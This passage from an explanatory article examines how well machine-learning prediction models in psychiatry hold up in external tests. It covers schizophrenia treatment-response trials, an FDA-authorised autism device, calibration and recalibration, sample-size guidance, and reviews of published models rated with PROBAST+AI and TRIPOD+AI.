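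The most thorough comparison of these levels in psychiatry concerns treatment response, not diagnosis. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tried to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks in an antipsychotic trial. They had data on 1,513 patients from five trials that used the same symptom scale and collected similar information. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one older adults and one teenagers.

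The models could use 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and the treatment each patient received. Chekroud and colleagues trained an elastic net and tested it in four ways that they had preregistered in 2016:

| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the training patients | 72% | 66–77% | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 60% | 56–67% | 3 of 5 |
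| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 54% | 48–61% | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 54% | 50–58% | 2 of 5 |

Random forests and other definitions of improvement gave the same pattern. Of the 18-point total drop, 12 points came between the training patients and cross-validation, which is ordinary overfitting. Cross-validation could not predict the further 6-point drop to 54%.

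For each trial, Chekroud and colleagues tested 400 combinations of penalties and reported the cross-validated accuracy of the best one. Choosing settings by their results may also account for part of that further drop, and it matters most in the trial with only 99 older adults.

In Psychiatric News' *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance*, Chekroud compares small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, after which doctors expect many promising candidates to fail.

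### Different trials or too many predictors

Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure. One is that the patients may have differed too much between trials, since a diagnosis of schizophrenia covers people at very different stages of illness. But the models rarely transferred even between the most similar trials.

Another possible problem is that the trials did not record patients' social circumstances, which have predicted outcomes in first-episode psychosis. More patients might also have allowed a more detailed model. Chekroud and colleagues doubt that brain scans or genetic data would help much.

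Finally, the outcome may depend on the trial itself, for example on how staff recruited and treated patients. A model trained on one trial cannot learn the effect of anything that was the same for everyone in it. However, large companies ran all five trials to similar standards, and ordinary clinics differ from one another much more.

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler cause in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*: 217 predictors were too many for so few patients. The shrinkage formula supports this explanation. With an R² of 0.1, it requires about 18,400 people for 217 parameters, although it is only a rough guide for a penalised model.

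To test their explanation, they pooled 18 placebo-controlled trials, including the five that Chekroud and colleagues had used. They drew training and test patients at random from the pool, so differences between trials could not separate the two sets. They then trained models on 33 predictors (30 symptom ratings, age, sex and treatment), with and without added columns of random numbers:

| Model | 33 predictors | 33 predictors plus noise |
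|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 58% | 54% (184 noise columns) |
| Random forest | 61% | 53% (104 noise columns) |

With the noise, balanced accuracy was about as low as in the left-out trials. Useless predictors are therefore enough to cause the failure, even when the trials do not differ. A penalty does not reliably remove them if the useful predictors are weak. In simulated data with 50 useful predictors, 450 useless ones and 1,600 training cases, the elastic net reached 93% of the best possible performance when each useful predictor had a correlation of 0.15 with the outcome, but 41% when the correlation was 0.05.

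A combination of five models using the 33 predictors had a balanced accuracy of 60% when trained on 384 patients and 63% when trained on 4,384. In three further trials not used in training, the version trained on 4,384 patients had a balanced accuracy of 68%. Outcomes in those trials may have been easier to predict because there was no placebo group and fewer patients dropped out.

Hieronymus and colleagues have shown that too many predictors could explain the failure, but not that they caused it. Their elastic net improved by only four points when the noise was removed, and the results from the original five trials fit both versions. They chose the 33 predictors partly because they had done well in earlier analyses. They acknowledge that the models may rely on something trivial. Remission meant scoring "mild" or better on eight symptoms, so patients who started close to that limit were more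 likely to reach it. Such a pattern would transfer between trials but would do little to help a doctor choose a drug.

Other treatment models have transferred well. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports on models trained on either 594 people with established schizophrenia or 323 with first-episode psychosis. The models predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 62 to 69% within their own cohort and 64 to 66% in the other cohort, and models using eight or nine variables did about as well as those using the full set. In *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care*, which covers 6,452 patients at three Dutch organisations, the AUC was 0.77 to 0.80 whether the researchers tested a model at its own organisation or at another. This was a milder test than moving from teenagers to older adults, because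 the organisations shared a country and a type of care. These results suggest that poor transfer is not inevitable and that using fewer predictors makes it less likely.

### Diagnostic models that kept their accuracy

*A small number of abnormal brain connections predicts adult autism spectrum disorder* describes a model trained on brain scans from Japan and applied, without retuning, to 44 autistic adults and 44 matched controls from seven American sites. The model was 75% accurate, with an AUC of 0.76. Guessing would do that well about once in 700,000 attempts.

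With 88 people, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 66% to 84%. A shortcut based on the Japanese scanners could hardly have worked at seven American sites, but the model could still have relied on a difference common to both countries, for example if autistic people moved more in the scanner. The test also compared autistic people with typical adults, so it doesn't show whether the model can distinguish autism from other conditions.

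A smaller schizophrenia study, *Electroconvulsive therapy-induced brain functional connectivity predicts therapeutic efficacy in patients with schizophrenia*, found an accuracy of 84% in leave-one-out cross-validation and 75% in a separate group of 33 patients and 20 controls. The nine-point difference is only slightly more than one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

An external result can also look better than it is. One depression model in the review by Crema and colleagues was 74% accurate in cross-validation and 75% accurate in an external sample of 83 patients and 25 controls. Labelling everyone in the external sample as depressed would have been 77% accurate. The model's specificity in that sample was 32%, with a confidence interval from 15% to 54%, and its balanced accuracy was 60%.

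### When the patients change

A model can fail elsewhere even if it has not overfitted. He, Sakuma and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Schizophrenia Classification*, tested a Japanese model that they had trained on an online survey of 223 people who reported having schizophrenia and 1,776 healthy controls. It used 76 answers about health, habits and social circumstances. The new test took place among psychiatric outpatients at a university hospital, where psychiatrists had made the diagnoses:

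| | Held-out survey participants | Hospital outpatients |
|---|---|---|
| People without schizophrenia | Healthy controls | 56 with depression, 32 with bipolar disorder, 1 with obsessive–compulsive disorder |
| Sensitivity | 56% | 75% |
| Specificity | 96% | 44% |
| Balanced accuracy | 76% | 60% |

In the external cohorts, the model recognised more of the patients with schizophrenia, but it also flagged more than half of the people with depression or bipolar disorder. This suggests that overfitting was not the main problem, because it should have made the model worse at recognising schizophrenia. The most important features were use of sleep medication, age, household income, type of employment and bedtime. Most of these differ between psychiatric patients in general and healthy people, so the model had probably learned to recognise mental illness more than schizophrenia specifically.

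He et al. tested no healthy people at the hospital, so their results don't show whether the 96% specificity for healthy people holds there. They suggest adding patients with other disorders to the training data. That would address the likely cause, whereas adding more healthy controls would not.

When a model fails at a new site, testing it on new patients from the original site can help show whether it was overfitted, since an overfitted model should fail there too. The researchers can also train a fresh model at the new site with the same method. If the fresh model does well, the signs of the disorder or the measurements probably differ between the sites. If it also does badly, the patients at the new site may be harder to tell apart.

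### An autism device in the intended clinic

Canvas Dx, a device made by the American company Cognoa, helps doctors diagnose autism in children aged 18 months to six years. It combines a parent's questionnaire, a doctor's questionnaire and trained analysts' ratings of two home videos. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* reports that in Cognoa's early research, seven of the 93 items in a standard autism interview could classify autism with 99.9% accuracy.

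Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*, then ran a prospective test at 14 sites. They enrolled children whose parents or doctors were worried about their development, and at least two specialists had to agree on each diagnosis without seeing the device's result. The developers had worked with the US Food and Drug Administration to set minimum predictive values in advance, and the device could decline to answer:

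| Device result | Autism | No autism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

81% of the device's positive results and 98% of its negative results were correct, above the minimums of 65% and 85%. But the device gave a result for only 32% of the children. The reported sensitivity of 98% excludes the 58 autistic children who received no result. When they are included, the device identified 52% of the children with autism.

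All 15 children with a false positive result had another developmental or behavioural condition. These errors would not have appeared in a study of only autistic and typically developing children. This evaluation still had weaknesses, since 286 of the 711 enrolled children did not complete it, many because of the pandemic, and some of the researchers worked for Cognoa.

Cognoa adjusted the device's thresholds in 2023 so that more children would get a definite result. *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review, reports that among 254 children tested after the device reached the market, 63% received a definite result, and 92% of the positive results were correct. The device may be no more accurate than it was in the original test, where 47% of the children with a definite result had autism. If that share rose to 72%, the same sensitivity and specificity would make 92% of positive results correct.

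*Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* reports that the device now also sorts children without a definite result into low, moderate and high likelihood of autism. These categories could make the device more useful to doctors, but they need separate testing.

### How many people an external test needs

A common guideline is that an external test needs at least 100 people with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. It comes from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn from a large dataset. With 100 patients, a sensitivity of 69% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and with 200 it is about 6.

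Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found simulation more reliable than such rules of thumb, because the number depends on the model and on what the researchers want to measure. Suppose patients score one standard deviation higher than controls, the groups are equal in size and the model is well calibrated. The approximate requirements are:

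| Quantity | Margin of error (95%) | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of 0.76 | ±0.05 | 350 |
| Calibration slope of 1 | ±0.2 | 590 |
| Sensitivity of 69% | ±5 percentage points | 660 |

The calibration slope measures whether the scores are too extreme. With 80 people, its margin of error is about ±0.54, so a test of that size can hardly distinguish a well-calibrated model from one whose scores are twice as extreme as they should be.

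If a clinic recruits consecutive patients and one in five has the disorder, finding 200 patients with it would take 1,500 hours of diagnostic interviews, so hospitals have a strong reason to share the work. A smaller external test can still reveal a large failure, as the test on 150 outpatients in Japan did, but it cannot confirm that a model works as well as before.

### Calibration and local updating

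*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* notes that when a model performs poorly in new data, the problem is more likely to be its calibration than its ability to distinguish people with the outcome from those without it. An external test that reports only the AUC would miss poor calibration.

To check calibration, researchers fit a small logistic regression in the new cohort, with the model's own score as the only feature:

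corrected score = a + b × original score

A well-calibrated model has a calibration intercept a of 0 and a calibration slope b of 1. If b is below 1, the scores are too extreme, which is typical of overfitting. If b is 1 and a is negative, the predicted probabilities are too high, often because the disorder is rarer in the new clinic.

Suppose the new clinic gives a = −1.5 and b = 0.5. A patient with a score of 2 originally had a predicted probability of 88%. The corrected score is −1.5 + 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and the corrected probability is 38%. A doctor might treat the patient at 88% but ask more questions at 38%.

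The same two numbers can repair the model for local use. Updating can go further, but each step needs more data:

- **A new constant.** This corrects the average prediction. In a clinic where 20% of people have the disorder, estimating that share to within five percentage points takes about 250 people.
- **A new constant and slope.** This also corrects scores that are too extreme or too cautious.
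- **New weights for every feature.** This amounts to training again. With 30 blood markers and an R² of 0.2, the shrinkage formula requires about 1,200 people.

Recalibrating a model with a new constant or a positive slope does not change its AUC, so the blood and urine test would still have an AUC of 0.62 in its weakest cohort. Recalibration helps most when a model ranks people well but uses the wrong cut-off. That may be part of the problem in *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning*, in which most models had AUCs above chance and high specificity in an independent dataset but missed many of the people who developed psychosis.

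An updated model needs to be tested on people whose data did not go into the update. A large care provider can do this routinely by updating the model on one year's patients and testing it on the next year's. Chekroud and colleagues recommend testing on later patients as a practical option for providers that build a model for their own patients, but warn that the model may still fail in a different population.

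### Whether a model can be validated for good

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) state the sceptical view in their title, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* similarly objects that "validated" has no clear definition and that people may wrongly take it as approval for clinical use.

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a model's true AUC varies between clinics with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an external test at one clinic gives 0.75 with a standard error of 0.025. The standard error for predicting its AUC at another clinic is

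√(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.025²) = 0.075

The two 0.05 terms represent how far the AUC at the tested clinic and at the next one may each lie from the average. The AUC at the next clinic could plausibly be between 0.60 and 0.90. Five such tests averaging 0.75 would narrow that range to about 0.64 to 0.86. Even unlimited tests would narrow it only to 0.65 to 0.85, because the true AUC differs between clinics.

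One successful external test is still useful. The American test of the Japanese autism model nearly rules out that the model had learned only noise. It also gives other teams a reason to pay for a larger test, which cross-validation accuracy alone often does not.

The sceptical view is right that calling a model "validated" is not enough. Anyone who claims that a model works should specify the patients, the setting, the period and the decision the model is meant to support. The autism device has good evidence for children with developmental concerns who receive a definite result, but that evidence does not extend to adults or to screening every child. A clinic similar to those tested can reasonably start using such a model if it checks calibration on its own patients and repeats the check when referrals or measurements change.

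## How published psychiatric models measure up

Few published psychiatric models have passed an external test, and most come from studies with fewer than 200 people. Several reviews have counted how many models have these weaknesses, and some have also rated how trustworthy the reported accuracies are.

### Brain-imaging studies up to 2022

Chen and colleagues searched for English-language studies, published from 1990 to July 2021, that used machine learning on brain-imaging data to tell psychiatric patients from healthy people. They found 41,980 records and kept 476 studies, nearly two thirds of them on schizophrenia, autism or ADHD.

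Of the 476 studies, 348 (73%) had fewer than 200 participants and 401 (84%) had no test on an independent sample. Chen and colleagues also judged the cross-validation improper in 52% of the studies. That figure is not the share with leakage, because the scheme they criticise most is leave-one-out, which 40% of the studies used. Leave-one-out has other faults, but it doesn't by itself let test data into the training set. Average accuracy was 80% with leave-one-out and 77% with k-fold, and other differences between the studies could explain this small gap.

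Outsiders could rarely check the results. Only 24% of the studies reported balanced accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC together. In 58 studies, researchers said they shared their trained model, and in 91 they said they shared their data. Chen and colleagues found 19 of the models and 14 of the datasets when they checked.

The same group rated 555 imaging models published up to March 2022. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Meta-Analysis Finds High Risk of Bias*, the group judged 461 (83%) to be at high risk of bias and 398 (72%) to have too few participants. Morgado adds that the group considered none of the models applicable to clinical practice. The two surveys cover many of the same studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

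### Later reviews

Salazar de Pablo, Iniesta and colleagues (2024), in *Individualized prediction models in ADHD*, searched the literature up to December 2023 and found 100 models, 88 of them diagnostic. Although the reviewers had excluded studies that reported no validation, only seven models had an external test and only six had a calibration check. The reviewers rated 67 models at high risk of bias, eight at low risk and the rest unclear.

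Most of the high-risk ratings were for statistical analysis. Although 73 of the studies had a case–control design, the reviewers rated only nine at high risk for their choice of participants. That seems lenient, because clear cases are much easier to distinguish from healthy volunteers than from people with other disorders.

*Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (Walle and Bargshady, 2026) reviews 25 studies that combined several kinds of data. Most had fewer than 100 participants, and researchers frequently selected features on the full dataset before cross-validation. Walle and Bargshady don't report how many studies had this flaw. They could not obtain 79 of the 135 papers that looked eligible, so the 25 studies may not be typical.

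Crema and colleagues searched in November 2025 for depression papers published since 2015 that combined at least two kinds of data, and they list 19 diagnostic models. Of the 18 with a stated sample size, 13 had fewer than 200 people. Four of the 19 had an external test, but none of the six that separate depression from other disorders, or one kind of depression from another, did. One of the 19 was 99.8% accurate in 232 patients and 393 controls, using scans of brain structure and activity. The largest study on the list used similar scans and reached only about 70% accuracy in independent datasets, so the 99.8% result needs an external test.

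Reviews of psychosis and bipolar disorder cover prediction more than diagnosis. Martinotti and colleagues searched for psychosis studies up to February 2025 and found 25, with 2,436 participants in total, of whom 627 developed psychosis. The average study had about 97 participants, including about 25 who developed psychosis. *Optimizing Treatment Strategies in the Bipolar Disorder Spectrum With Classical AI Approaches* (2026) covers 35 studies of treatment, only two of which included a test on independent patients. Both used records of more than 44,000 people.

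Studies that use phone and wearable data are among the smallest. Morgado cites reviews of this field in which the median study had about 60 participants and 2% of studies tested their models on external data.

| Review | What it covers | Search up to | Sample sizes | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 476 imaging studies | July 2021 | 73% under 200 | 16% |
| Salazar de Pablo and colleagues | 100 ADHD models | December 2023 | 10 to 238,696 | 7% |
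| Crema and colleagues | 19 diagnostic models for depression | November 2025 | 72% under 200 | 21% |
| *Optimizing Treatment Strategies in the Bipolar Disorder Spectrum With Classical AI Approaches* | 35 bipolar treatment studies | November 2025 | About 10 to 530,000 | 6% |
| Reviews cited by Morgado | Phone and wearable data | Not stated | 76% under 100 | 2% |

### Whether practice has improved

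In Chen and colleagues' data, practice improved up to 2021. Samples grew, and both k-fold cross-validation and testing on an independent sample became more common. Scores on the team's own five-star quality scale also rose, though the team still rated 89% of the models as low quality.

The average reported accuracy, however, was 84% in both 2011 and 2015 and 85% in 2020. If better methods had removed much of the inflation, the average should have fallen, unless the models improved by about the same amount. They may have, since the share of studies using deep learning or similarly complex models rose from zero in 2012 to about a third in 2020.

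The evidence is too thin to tell whether there has been progress since 2021. The shares in the last column of the table come from different disorders and kinds of data, and several of the reviews include papers from 2015 or earlier, which would hide a recent change. Crema and colleagues' 21% is four models out of 19, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 43%. At least three of those four date from 2024 or 2025, which is a mild sign of progress. Repeating Chen and colleagues' search with the same criteria for 2022 to 2026 would give a much better answer.

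### How PROBAST+AI rates a study

Most risk-of-bias ratings of prediction models come from PROBAST, a tool from 2019. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates it to cover machine learning as well as regression. The new version has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it.

Moons and colleagues compare a model to a drug, which a company develops once but others can test many times. Faults in development tend to produce a poor model, while faults in evaluation produce a wrong estimate of the model's performance, which they call bias. A careful evaluation of a badly built model can therefore have a low risk of bias, because it gives an accurate estimate of the model's poor performance.

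Both parts of the tool cover the participants, the features, the label and the analysis. Reviewers answer each question with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, no information or, where it fits, not applicable. They then rate each of the four areas as low, high or unclear, and a single "no" does not force a high rating.

In an invented study, a team records the speech of 60 inpatients with bipolar disorder on a ward and 60 healthy students in a laboratory. Software extracts 300 features from each recording. The team keeps the 20 features that differ most between the groups across all 120 people, trains a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, and reports 84% accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation. The team concludes that the model could help doctors tell bipolar disorder from depression.

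The most relevant questions, in simplified wording, would get these answers:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Are the participants representative? | No | Inpatients and healthy students, nobody with depression |
| Did the team measure features in the same way for everyone? | No | Ward and laboratory |
| Was the sample large enough to develop the model? | No | 300 candidate features would need nearly 12,000 people at an R² of 0.2 |
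| Did the team take steps against overfitting? | Yes | Ridge penalty |
| Did the team go beyond testing on the training data? | Yes | Cross-validation |
| Was the sample large enough to evaluate the model? | No | 60 patients, when a common guideline is at least 100 |
| Did the team repeat every development step in each round? | No | It selected the 20 features once, on everyone |
| Did the team use suitable measures of performance? | No | Accuracy only, no calibration |

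A question about leakage would also have applied if the team had used a single training and test split. Two more questions apply when researchers balance the groups artificially: whether they recalibrated the model and whether they tested it on data they had not balanced.

Reviewers would rate the study as a high concern for both development and evaluation. They would also have serious concerns about its applicability, meaning whether it fits the intended use, because the model was never trained or tested on patients with depression.

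The overall rating doesn't show that one of these faults is much worse than the others. If all 300 features were noise, selecting 20 of them on the full dataset would still give an accuracy of roughly 80%, so the reported 84% is almost no evidence that the two groups' recordings differ. If the team had selected the features inside each round and still reached 84%, the recordings would almost certainly differ, although the cause might be the echo of the room. The study could get the same high rating in either case.

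### What TRIPOD+AI asks authors to report

Reviewers can answer such questions only if the paper contains the information. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist of the minimum that researchers should report about a prediction model.

The speech study team would have to meet the items on participants by saying where and when it recruited each group, whom it excluded and how many people took part in each analysis. It would have to meet the item on sample size by explaining why it used 120. To cover leakage and validation, it would have to describe how it used the data for training and testing, including how it chose the features. It would also have to give confidence intervals, provide enough detail for others to apply the model, and say whether the data and code are available.

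A team can follow the whole checklist and still have a leak. If it reports that it selected the features using all 120 people, it meets the reporting requirement, but readers can also see the fault. Fuller reporting would have settled most of the cases in which Danylenko and Unold could not rule out a leak in speech studies of depression.

*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) presents a system reviewers can use to score how fully papers follow the checklist. The system is meant to make reporting comparable between fields.

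### What a high-risk rating means

A model rated at high risk of bias may still be as accurate as reported, but the evidence for its accuracy is weak. Some reviewers give this rating mainly because nobody has tested the model elsewhere. *A review of the application of digital phenotyping*, which covers depression around childbirth, rates models without an external test as high risk unless they come from a large dataset with internal validation. Moons and colleagues also allow a lower rating for such models. Under this rule, the Japanese autism model would probably have been rated high risk before its American test, in which it was 75% accurate.

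An external test also matters less if a hospital wants a model only for its own patients, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a 2026 review of 264 studies, rates 98% of them at high risk and none at low risk, so the rating doesn't help readers choose between them. The review notes that the rating also does not distinguish faulty methods from the mere lack of an external test.

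It is also unclear how well the ratings predict inflated results. Salazar de Pablo and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC between seven ADHD studies at low risk and 44 at high risk. The estimated difference was 5.5 percentage points with a standard error of 3.9, so the data are compatible with no difference and with one of more than ten points. But Chen and colleagues found that imaging studies with higher quality scores reported lower accuracies, as we would expect if poor methods inflate results.

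Reviewers also disagree. In the Parkinson's review, the team replaced its earlier judgements about sample size with a fixed rule, and the answer stayed the same for only 146 of the 264 studies. *Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes* describes similar disagreement between three reviews of models for diabetes after pregnancy. One found mostly low risk, another had more concerns, and the newest rated every study at high risk. But the newest used PROBAST+AI while the other two used the older tool, and only about a third of the studies overlapped, so reviewers' judgement may explain only part of the difference.

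The choice of rating tool can matter even more. Martinotti and colleagues rated 80% of the psychosis studies they reviewed as high quality on an adapted version of the Newcastle–Ottawa Scale. The scale awards stars for a well-chosen cohort, control of confounders such as age and medication, and thorough follow-up, but not for avoiding leakage or overfitting. A study can therefore score well and still report a badly inflated accuracy.

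According to Diagnostic Imaging, the team that rated the 555 imaging models acknowledged that it may have overestimated the risk of bias because it had no benchmark suited to the field. The counts of participants and external tests are more trustworthy than the ratings because they require less judgement. But the threshold of 200 people is arbitrary, and 31% of Chen and colleagues' studies reused public datasets, which means many of the 476 studies share participants.

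### When a small study is worth doing

Small studies are still worth running, because it would make little sense to spend $1 million to $2 million scanning 1,000 people for a measurement that nobody has tried on 80.

Suppose researchers have 100 ideas for a diagnostic rule, each fixed in advance, such as a cut-off on one blood marker. Ten of the rules have a true accuracy of 75%, and the other 90 are no better than chance. The researchers test each rule on a new group of 40 patients and 40 controls, and pursue those that reach 65% accuracy. A rule with a true accuracy of 75% passes about 98% of the time, and a rule no better than chance passes about 0.5% of the time. About ten rules pass, and nearly all of them have a true accuracy of 75%. Testing all 100 rules takes 8,000 people, compared with 100,000 if each test had 1,000.

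This screening would often miss weak signals, since a rule with a true accuracy of 60% would pass only about a fifth of the time. It also depends on a clean test, because nearly all the useless ideas would pass if the researchers selected features the way the speech team in the invented example did.

Small studies can also answer questions that have little to do with accuracy. If 12 of 30 patients take off a wristband within a week, the researchers learn before training any model that many patients may not keep it on. A small test can also refute a large claim, and could have refuted the one in the retracted suicide study.

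Moons and colleagues distinguish bias from imprecision, meaning the wide confidence interval that a small test set produces. A small study can be imprecise without being biased, although reviewers using PROBAST+AI also consider sample size when they judge the risk of bias. To avoid bias, researchers should choose a few features before looking at the data, measure patients and controls under the same conditions, and exclude the people in the test set from every training step. They should also report the confidence interval and the number of model versions they tried, and decide beforehand what result would justify a larger study.

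Teams also need to publish their failures. If only one rule in 1,000 were genuine, about five useless rules would pass the 65% threshold for each genuine one, and readers who saw only the successes would not know how many rules had failed. Testing each successful rule on another 80 people would remove nearly all of the useless ones.
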